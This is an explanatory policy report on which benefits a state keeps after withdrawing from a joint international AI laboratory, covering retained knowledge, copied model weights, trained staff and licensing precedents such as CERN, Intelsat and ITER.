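# What a state keeps after leaving an AI agreement: knowledge, model weights and trained people

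## What joint AI research would give its members

A joint laboratory for artificial intelligence (AI) is a research body that several states fund, staff and govern together. It would usually belong to a wider AI regime, which is a standing agreement among states on AI, with rules, shared institutions and benefits for members. Members would pool money, computers and researchers, and each would receive some mixture of computing time, use of the laboratory's models, votes, income, research results and experience for its own scientists. A member that left would lose some of these benefits but keep others, because nobody can make an engineer forget a method or be certain that every copy of a file is gone. This matters to the remaining members because a benefit that a state keeps after leaving gives it no reason to stay.

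As of late 2026, no treaty with a joint AI laboratory exists, and the nearest things to one are declarations. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it at the start, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By mid-October the number of countries was above 30, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The signatories also want to explore a new international institution that would set standards and help verify other people's models, but would not build its own.

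Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Canada's AI minister has discussed an international safety organisation with counterparts in the G7 group of large democracies. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada signed the declaration in November alongside other governments and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence on what a laboratory's members would receive is limited to a handful of proposals by researchers.

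### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. It is built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through long sequences of multiplication and addition. The output depends on the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

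Training sets a model's weights, which start out more or less random. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and images. The network guesses the next piece of a passage, and the training program compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next guess. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions and carries out tasks. It uses a smaller amount of more expensive material, such as worked answers from experts and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

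Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the training data, the original computers or the people who built it. A laboratory can therefore let a member use a model in two ways. With weight transfer, the member gets its own copy of the weights. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the member does not control, and the member sends requests and receives answers over a connection called an API.

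The main economic argument for joint AI research is the cost of training. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, note that running a model costs more as more people use it, while training costs the same however many users there are. A group of countries can split that fixed cost. They projected that a leading training run would go from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. These projections extend past growth rates, a method they warn has serious limitations. Whatever the exact cost of training, a state with a copy of the weights avoids it.

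A laboratory also produces more than the model. Some of its output is public, such as papers and released code. Much more stays inside, including knowledge of which data to use and in what order, which settings keep a large run stable, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading developers protect this kind of knowledge as trade secrets and seldom patent it, since a patent would reveal it. Laboratories also keep records of failure. A frontier programme involves many experiments and abandoned approaches, and a team that knows which ones failed can avoid the expense of trying them.

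Joint research would also give members tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from practitioners and find hard to write down, and staff who have it. Abecassis and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that methods and people matter a lot. The American company Meta seemed to struggle to reach the frontier despite ample computing power and data, partly, they suggest, because it had too few leading researchers. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier with less money, through better design and narrower focus. Both are outsiders' interpretations in a memo that argues for pooling talent, so they are only suggestive. If they are roughly right, a state that left a laboratory with its trained people and notes would keep something valuable, even without any model weights.

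### What the main proposals offer

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a note by the philosopher William MacAskill with a plain-English draft treaty attached. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill bases the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s. The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, four English-speaking allies and four countries important to chipmaking. Members would get votes, the right to buy frontier chips, and a share of the profit in proportion to their investment, while the organisation would own the models.

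Members would also get what non-members "in good standing" get, including paid API access to the models the organisation opens up. A non-member earns that standing by not training very large models without permission and by not attacking members. A state that left but met both conditions could apparently keep buying access much as before, though the draft has no withdrawal clause to confirm this. MacAskill presents the draft as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

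Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources but too little of either to keep up with the United States and China on their own. Members would have guaranteed, cheap access to jointly developed models and licences to build on them. They would also regularly share research findings and the industrial secrets they develop together. The proposal leaves open whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally for members, release them to everyone or combine these approaches. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent.

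Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. Users in member countries could access its model through a central API. Or the partnership could send the weights over secure channels to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access there. The United States would probably make the decisions. It would consult its allies, who could withdraw if they disliked the results.

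Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that supplies nuclear fuel to power stations in many countries under international inspection. The comparison holds for inspection but not for what happens when a state leaves, because a power station uses up its fuel and needs new supplies, while a model does not wear out with use.

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) focus more on danger than on economic benefit. They base their proposal on the highest-security biological laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, and discuss how to keep sensitive research from leaking and how to respond if it reveals a threat to global security. Such a laboratory would presumably share warnings and safety findings more freely than models.

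In all of these except the last, the core members are on fairly friendly terms. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals back one laboratory and staff it from both countries. Belfield considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of the risk of espionage and theft. Whether the members are rivals also matters if one leaves with the laboratory's methods, since a friendly state would then be a nuisance or a competitor, but a rival might be a military threat.

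### What happens to each benefit on exit

A state withdraws from a treaty when it formally ends its own participation while the treaty stays in force among the other members. Termination ends the treaty for every member, and expulsion is the removal of a state by the other members. Treaties that allow withdrawal commonly require written notice followed by a waiting period, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a year under the Paris climate agreement. The state remains a member during that period, normally with a member's access.

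From here on, "the leaver" is the state that withdraws and "the remaining members" are the states that stay. The host state is the one where the laboratory's computers or models are physically located. The table shows the position of a leaver that is not the host state on the day after its withdrawal takes effect. No single proposal offers everything listed in the table.

| Benefit | What the member had | The day after exit |
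|---|---|---|
| Computing time | An allowance on the laboratory's machines | The operators close the account |
| Hosted access | Use of the models through an API | The operators cut the connection; answers already received stay with the leaver |
| Votes and profit | A say in decisions and a share of income | The vote ends; future payments stop if the treaty allows it; past payments stay |
| Right to buy chips | A place in the queue for advanced chips | Sales stop; chips already delivered go on working |
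| Published papers | The same papers as everyone else | No change |
| Member-only methods | Internal reports, code and training recipes | New ones stop arriving; the leaver keeps what it has read or copied |
| Copied weights | Its own copy of a model | The copy still runs on the leaver's chips; newer versions stop |
| Know-how | Teams with practice in building and running models | The skill stays with the teams |
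| Trained nationals | Citizens with experience at the laboratory | Those at home stay; those still abroad may or may not return |

Recallable benefits are those that the remaining members can end without the help of the state that is leaving. Computing time, hosted access and votes are clear examples. The leaver keeps its retained benefits, such as a method it has learned or a model it has copied, whatever the other members do. A treaty obligation to delete copied model weights would be worth having, but the copy would remain a retained benefit as long as the leaver alone could decide whether to delete it.

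Several rows cover both benefits the leaver has already received, which the other members cannot take back, and benefits not yet sent, which they can withhold. Chips are the clearest example, because the remaining members can refuse to send more but cannot switch off those already delivered unless the chips are designed to allow it. Belfield describes chips with a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed electronic certificate, without which the chip slows down or stops. Such chips would let the remaining members withdraw a benefit the leaver would otherwise keep, though the technique still needs development.

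A host state that left would be in a much stronger position than any other departing member. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security, so Washington could cut off any ally's hosted access, but no ally could do the same to Washington. MacAskill's draft treaty would put half the computing power in the United States, with two safeguards against an American takeover of the project once it has succeeded. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights if that proves technically possible.

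A recallable benefit is worth less to the state receiving it because others can switch it off, and some states would join a regime to escape that risk. This is a drawback of offering recallable benefits and as little else as possible. MacAskill's draft comes close to doing so, since members get money, votes and access while the organisation keeps the models. Abecassis and colleagues warn bridge powers against relying on American or Chinese models because the supplier could degrade or end the service. Hosted access from a joint laboratory would leave a small member similarly exposed to its partners. Abecassis and colleagues respond that members with differing interests would find it harder to agree on a blanket cut-off than a single government would. That is plausible for a member in good standing, but much less so for one that has just left.

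## Why retained benefits do not deter leaving

A state considering leaving an AI agreement compares its future as a member with its future outside. Benefits it would keep either way give it no reason to stay. They may make leaving more attractive, because a state with good methods and trained people can do more on its own.

### The stay-or-leave comparison

The argument needs four quantities, each a total value to the state over the years it plans for:

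- R is the value of the retained benefits it already holds, such as methods it has learned.
- F is the value of everything it expects to receive as a member from now on, including methods the laboratory has not yet shared.
- c is the cost of keeping the rules, such as contributions and inspections.
- G is what the state would gain from acting freely outside.

Staying is worth R + F − c, and leaving is worth R + G. Since both include R, it cancels, and the state does better to stay only if F − c is greater than G.

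G could be large. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals that would let only an international laboratory train models above a set amount of computation. Two of them set the limit at 10^23 and 10^24 operations, well below the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A state that left such a regime could again train advanced models itself, and it would do so better if it kept the laboratory's methods. G therefore probably rises with R.

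To take an example with invented numbers, suppose G is 20 plus half of R, and the laboratory gives a member a large package of methods worth 40.

| | Before the transfer | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| R, knowledge already held | 10 | 50 |
| F, benefits still to come | 60 | 20 |
| c, cost of the rules | 10 | 10 |
| G, gain from acting freely | 25 | 45 |
| Value of staying (R + F − c) | 60 | 60 |
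| Value of leaving (R + G) | 35 | 95 |

The value of staying does not change, because the transfer only moves 40 from F to R. The value of leaving rises by 60. Of this, 40 is the knowledge, which the state can now take with it, and 20 is the boost to its independent programme. Even if G had stayed at 25, leaving would be worth 75, which is more than staying.

The state is most tempted to leave just after the transfer. Before then, it has a good reason to wait. Later, new research at the laboratory adds to F again, while the old methods lose value with age. In the example, the state would want to stay once F had risen from 20 to above 55. A smaller transfer also makes leaving less tempting. If the package had been worth 10, staying would still have been worth 60 and leaving only 50.

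Computing time works differently. A member that uses up this year's allowance still has next year's to look forward to, so delivery does not run down F in the same way. (The results of the computing do add to R.)

### Economic models of the same problem

Economists have studied this problem in the training of employees. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models an expert teaching a novice who has no money. The novice can leave at any time, keep everything learned so far and produce alone. The novice stays only for the lessons still to come, so an expert who taught everything on the first day would never get paid.

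The expert's most profitable plan is to give the first lesson free and then exchange further lessons for everything the novice produces. In Garicano and Rayo's 2017 version, the free lesson brings the novice to 1/e (about 37 per cent) of full output. As the novice produces more, they give more for each lesson, so each lesson has to be worth more. The arrangement ends when the expert has nothing left to teach.

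That ending suits an expert who has been selling lessons, but an AI regime needs its members to keep following the rules. A fixed stock of knowledge cannot give them a reason to stay indefinitely, however slowly the laboratory releases it. The regime must offer a steady supply of new research, or benefits that members continue to need, such as computing time. The expert in the model also controls exactly what the novice learns and when. A laboratory with staff from many countries would have much less control, since researchers learn from each other as they work.

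Garicano and Rayo apply their model to the French food company Danone and the Chinese drinks maker Wahaha, which formed a joint venture in 1996. Danone wanted a share of the growing Chinese market, and Wahaha wanted to learn Danone's technology. By 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks on its own, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel business. Danone owned 51 per cent of the venture but lost its court cases in China. In 2009 it settled for $300 million and left the intellectual property with Wahaha.

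The case fits the model well, though Garicano and Rayo chose it as an illustration and rely mostly on press reports. The two companies were also fighting over a trademark, and Danone had to litigate in its partner's home courts. A joint laboratory could have a similar problem, because a court ruling against a departing state is of little use if that state's own authorities have to enforce it.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, just as a state cannot take back knowledge it has shared. Each player can punish the other only by refusing to go further, so neither can safely give a lot at once. They raise their cooperation gradually and, under fairly general conditions, never reach the level that would be best for both. The model is only a partial guide to withdrawal because the players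 cannot leave, but it suggests that members would share cautiously even if nobody planned to leave.

### Where the argument is weaker

Retained benefits can still persuade states to join. A state outside the regime does not yet have the laboratory's knowledge, so all of it counts as a future benefit of membership. Such benefits can therefore be very effective at attracting members without giving them any reason to stay. A state could also join in order to collect the knowledge and then leave. If the other members suspect this, they will probably share less with everyone.

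The comparison also leaves out how other governments would treat a state that leaves. They might trust it less in later negotiations on AI, trade or defence, and for some states this could matter more than anything the laboratory offers. In the example, the expected damage would have to exceed 35 to keep the state in just after the large transfer. That seems possible for a small state that depends on the other members, but less likely for a major power whose cooperation the other members need elsewhere. Giving the notice the treaty requires would also limit the damage to a state's reputation, because it would have broken no promise.

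Finally, R cancels only if the knowledge is worth as much outside the regime as inside it. Some of it may be worth less outside, because a team that has learned to train models on the laboratory's machines may have nothing comparable at home. If the state in the example could use only half of its knowledge after leaving, its retained stock would be worth 25 and G would fall to 32.5. Leaving would then be worth 57.5, slightly less than the 60 from staying. Garicano and Rayo find that their main results still hold when knowledge loses some of its value outside the relationship. But the size of the loss can determine whether a particular state leaves, and for AI that loss depends heavily on access to chips.

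### Knowledge without chips

A recent American rule gives some evidence of what happens when a capable developer loses computing power. The United States already required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same kinds of chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap.

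Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers later. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up the computing across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

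The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if the rule cuts off all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is a forecast about a rule that is only weeks old, but it suggests that a team with all its know-how intact could slow to half its usual pace or less.

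Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows how methods can partly make up for scarce computing. The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay Z.AI's next flagship model until 2027. The model was already late, partly because of American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Z.AI has meanwhile released an upgrade of a model with 750 billion parameters (weights), and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. If that is right, good methods become more valuable when chips are scarce, and a state that left the agreement would keep those methods.

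Companies can also get around chip restrictions. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in July 2026 that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

The evidence applies only partly to a joint laboratory. The United States can impose such a rule because the chips depend on American technology. A state that leaves the laboratory and loses its computing time there may be able to rent more elsewhere. The threat of losing computing time would be much stronger if the members included the main chipmaking countries, as they would in MacAskill's draft treaty, than in a partnership of middle powers. It would have little effect on a state with large data centres of its own.

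### Safety knowledge that should survive exit

Safety knowledge is often an exception to the argument so far that whatever a leaver keeps is a loss to the remaining members. A state that leaves will probably go on building AI, and the remaining members would be safer if it knew how to test its models for dangerous behaviour and keep them under human control. An accident with an advanced model in one country could harm people in many others.

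Rivals have shared safety technology for this reason before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. American officials could explain the early devices without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

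AI safety methods are sometimes hard to separate from the rest of the technology. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues name three other risks of working with a rival on safety. The work could help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let the rival plant hidden weaknesses in shared systems.

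They judge verification and common protocols easier to share than other areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A method for checking that figure does little to help anyone build a better model. Common protocols, such as standards for reporting accidents, mostly record what all sides already know.

Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share because they require techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which a rival could use to improve its own models. Shared infrastructure is also riskier, since a partner could use computers meant for safety research for other purposes. These are expert judgements rather than experimental results, and Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of sharing.

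Their ranking concerns states that are working together, and withdrawal changes it somewhat. Shared computers are less of a worry after exit, unless the departing state hosts them. That state keeps its knowledge of verification, and may know the weak points of a system that the others still use to check one another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would also help after a withdrawal, because a former member gains little advantage from knowing a system that is secure even when everyone knows how it works.

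Safety knowledge can also make leaving more attractive, since a state that can avoid accidents has less to fear from working alone. Suppose that sharing it raises the chance that a member leaves from 10 to 15 per cent but halves the harm that member would do outside, from 100 units to 50. The expected harm then falls from 10 units to 7.5, and sharing is worthwhile as long as it less than doubles the chance of exit. The real values are unknown, and the harm falls only if the leaver uses the methods, which a state that left because it found safety rules too expensive might well not do.

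The remaining members could withhold safety methods to give each state another reason to stay, but a state that left anyway would then be more dangerous. It makes more sense to share methods that add little to capability with everyone, including non-members, and to rely on computing time and other benefits that can be withdrawn to keep states in the agreement.

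## Published methods and methods shared only among members

How much a state gains by leaving with a research method depends on who else has it. A laboratory can publish a method, share it only with its members, or keep it to itself. Even if the laboratory keeps the method to itself, outsiders may learn that something is possible when it announces a result or lets people use the finished model.

A state that leaves the agreement keeps its access to published methods, including those published after it leaves. A laboratory that published everything would therefore have to rely on computing time and other services to keep its members.

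Methods shared only among members give members an advantage over everyone else, and a state that leaves keeps that advantage. It can also destroy the advantage for the others by publishing the methods or trading them to a non-member. The remaining members would then be worse off even if the state that left never trained a model of its own.

Knowing only that something can be done is worth less than knowing the method, but it can still change what a government funds. Suppose a research programme would cost 100 and bring in 300 if it worked. A government that puts the chance of success at 20 per cent expects to get back 60, so it does not start. If another laboratory then achieves the result, the government might raise its estimate to 70 per cent and expect 210. It still has to find the method, but the programme now looks worth funding. A state that had left the agreement would keep learning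 of such results for as long as the laboratory announced them, and the state's trained staff would be well placed to use them.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed that the company had trained this ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make them more likely. The post also showed that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

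OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Other developers learned that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but not how to do it.

On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for o1. DeepSeek released the weights and described its method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

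DeepSeek started from a general model it had already built. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked them, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running the code. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Because answers were compared within the group, DeepSeek did not need to train a second model to estimate how good each one was. In a first experiment, this training alone raised the model's score in the mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training.

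The paper also described two approaches that had failed for DeepSeek: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and using a search technique of the kind found in game-playing programs. Laboratories usually keep such failures private. Outsiders had previously known only that the result was possible, and DeepSeek published most of the method for achieving it, though not its training data.

It is hard to tell how much o1 sped DeepSeek up. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison technique in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already working along similar lines. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples those models had generated. Moonshot AI described a broadly similar method the same week that R1 came out, which makes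 it less likely that DeepSeek was just lucky.

These were strong teams with chips and good models to start from, and most states have neither. But a state that had just left a joint laboratory might well have the people, and if it also had the chips it would resemble DeepSeek more than it would a typical outsider. It might then need only months to reproduce a result that the remaining members had announced but not explained. (How quickly methods lose their value in general is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

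### Rules on results at CERN, Intelsat and ITER

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. A member that leaves can still read the published results without a licence, so there is little to settle when it goes. It does lose its say in the organisation and its place in the joint work.

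The same article of the Convention rules out work for military requirements, which makes a duty to publish much easier to accept. A joint AI laboratory could refuse military projects too, but its general-purpose models and training methods would still have military uses.

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's draft treaty, shared its technology with members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the interim agreements of 1964 gave members who invested in the system free access to all inventions, technical data and information. Outside companies developed the satellites under contract. The European allies joined mainly for access to the technology and a say in how the system was run. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that European technology was not good enough.

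Forethought lists this access among the returns on a member's investment but doesn't say whether a member kept its rights to use the inventions after leaving. Either way, a departing member's engineers would have kept the technical data they already had. The consortium could have stopped providing satellite service more easily than it could have taken back that data.

Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, including Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. Forethought does not trace this competition to members' use of the shared data. European governments also had a substantial space research programme, which may have contributed, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 made regional systems more acceptable. The history does show that states unable to build a rival system when they join may be able to do so a decade or two later.

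The sharing had limits. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, and American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Forethought suggests that an AI project could give a few founding members full access to the technology and a larger group limited access. Fewer states could then leave with everything, but a founder's departure would do the most damage.

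ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in France, has the most detailed rules of the three. They distinguish between background intellectual property, which existed before the agreement came into force, and generated intellectual property, which comes out of the project. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, members must share both kinds under certain conditions, through licences or commercial arrangements. The terms depend on whether the user wants the technology for publicly funded fusion research, commercial fusion or something else.

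Under ITER's rules, a departing member also keeps its licences. The agreement's annex on intellectual property, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), provides that rights and obligations, "in particular all granted licenses", continue after a member withdraws or the whole agreement ends. The council that governs ITER must settle any remaining questions about intellectual property.

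The clause protects the remaining members as well as the one that leaves. ITER's members supply parts of the reactor, and some of those parts depend on technology that a member developed earlier. If licences ended on withdrawal, a departing state might be able to stop the others from using its contribution.

A joint AI laboratory that relied on members' existing code and data would have the same problem. Its treaty could instead end the licences held by a departing state while preserving those it had granted to others. States would probably be more reluctant to join on those terms, particularly small ones that feared being pushed out.

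### Why licences bind weakly on AI methods

Even a treaty that ended a leaver's licences would have a limited effect on AI methods. Withdrawing a licence can make further use of a method unlawful, but the former licensee still knows how to use it.

Licences work best alongside patents. A patent records who owns an invention. The inventor has to disclose how it works, and in return a government grants the right to stop others from using it in that country for a limited time. AI developers mostly rely on secrecy instead, so Abecassis and colleagues want any partnership agreement to protect what members bring with them and to set rules for sharing jointly developed industrial secrets as well as patents.

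Trade secret law generally forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it allows anyone to use a method they worked out independently. This would seriously hinder a claim against a state that had left the agreement. If that state's next model resembled the laboratory's, it could reply that its own researchers had found the same method, and the example of R1 would make that plausible.

The remaining members would also find it difficult to prove what the leaver had done. A fusion reactor built with a licensed component is a large physical object that other engineers may be able to inspect. Outsiders would learn much less from inspecting a finished AI model, because its answers and even its weights do not fully reveal how the developer trained it. If the leaver's own government was using the methods, the remaining members could also face the same trouble Danone did when it sued in its partner's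 home courts.

Licences would still matter to companies, though a defence ministry would have much less reason to care about them. A firm in the departing state that wanted to sell AI services in the remaining members' markets could be sued there, and might pay for a licence to avoid that.

### The 2026 dispute over cryptography

A current dispute in the United States concerns discoveries that could do harm if they spread. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and AI models have begun to find shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two of these shortcuts. One attack weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

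The companies handled later discoveries differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

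The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, is considering much tighter controls on AI-powered cryptography research, according to unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA might see significant findings first. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

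VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, which is one argument for containment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when.

Secrecy would also need to last only until people had replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use.

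The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the essay with approval, so they and Goldwasser largely agree. Their position is hard to reconcile with a long halt to the research.

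The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That general lag does not show how long a rival would need to find these particular weaknesses. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat support Goldwasser's point, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

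Because of the announcement, every capable laboratory also knows that there is something to find. Withholding the methods can still delay rivals, as the four months DeepSeek took to follow o1 suggest, and a delay of a few months is useful if people use it to replace vulnerable systems. The case for stopping the research is weaker because it depends on rivals not making the same discoveries in the meantime.

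If a joint laboratory made such a discovery, a state that left before the repairs were complete would take a dangerous secret with it. The remaining members could make the secret much less useful by quickly replacing the vulnerable systems, though messages the departing state had already intercepted would remain at risk. Members have no comparable way to make a training method less useful to a state that leaves with it.

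The NSA's proposals also show how a host state could take control of shared results. According to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it. American companies might have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or limit key research to American staff. A host state with similar powers could turn a method meant for all members into a national secret without leaving the agreement. Other members would want the treaty to rule that out before they sent their researchers.

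## Copied model weights

A member that receives a copy of a model's weights gets the product of the whole training programme, ready to use. Anyone with suitable software and chips can use the file, whereas a method needs skilled people to apply it, and trained staff can retire or move abroad. Every copy is as good as the original. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to protect weights from theft, says that a competitor that obtained a company's weights could run or adapt the model at negligible extra cost. A state that leaves an AI regime with a copy is in the same position, except that it got the file legally.

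### Size and running cost

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, but developers often store weights more compactly. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, so the file should be about 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it and measured 1.56 terabytes. The difference is probably scaling factors and some parts stored more precisely.

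That is small for a data centre. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes a machine with eight data drives of 3.84 terabytes, each of which could hold two copies of Kimi K3. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transmit a copy in about 21 minutes.

Running the model takes more equipment, because the chips normally hold all the weights in fast memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips, because each has at most 192 gigabytes of memory and eight can't quite hold the weights alone. The settings in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) also cover a pair of machines with older H200 chips, so a state that left the agreement and was cut off from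 the newest chips could still run the model. Smaller models need fewer chips; NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes running the model of that name, which has about a trillion weights, on four B200s.

Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour at the discounted rate for spare capacity, or about $560,000 for a full year. Abecassis and colleagues put a leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025, roughly a thousand times as much. When many users share the chips, each answer costs very little. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Serving a whole country would take many more machines, so the number of chips a departing state has limits how widely it can use its copy.

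Kimi K3 is also a strong model. In Moonshot's comparison, it scored 88.3 per cent on a test of practical computer work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed Fable 5 on a test of expert knowledge, scoring 43.5 per cent against 53.3. So in July 2026 a state could run a model close to the best public ones on a single machine.

Anyone holding a copy of the weights needs software that matches the model's design. vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program reuses earlier computation before it could run Kimi K3 efficiently, and they did much of this before the weights came out. If a joint laboratory's model had an unusual design unknown to outsiders, a thief with only the weights would have a lot of engineering to do, but a departing member that had been running the model would already have the software.

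### What the holder can and cannot do

A state that leaves with its own copy of the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, and no operator can see its requests or limit their number. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a fairly small set of examples, which could adapt it to the country's language or to military work that the laboratory had ruled out. The model may also be more capable than the remaining members thought when they handed it over. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised.

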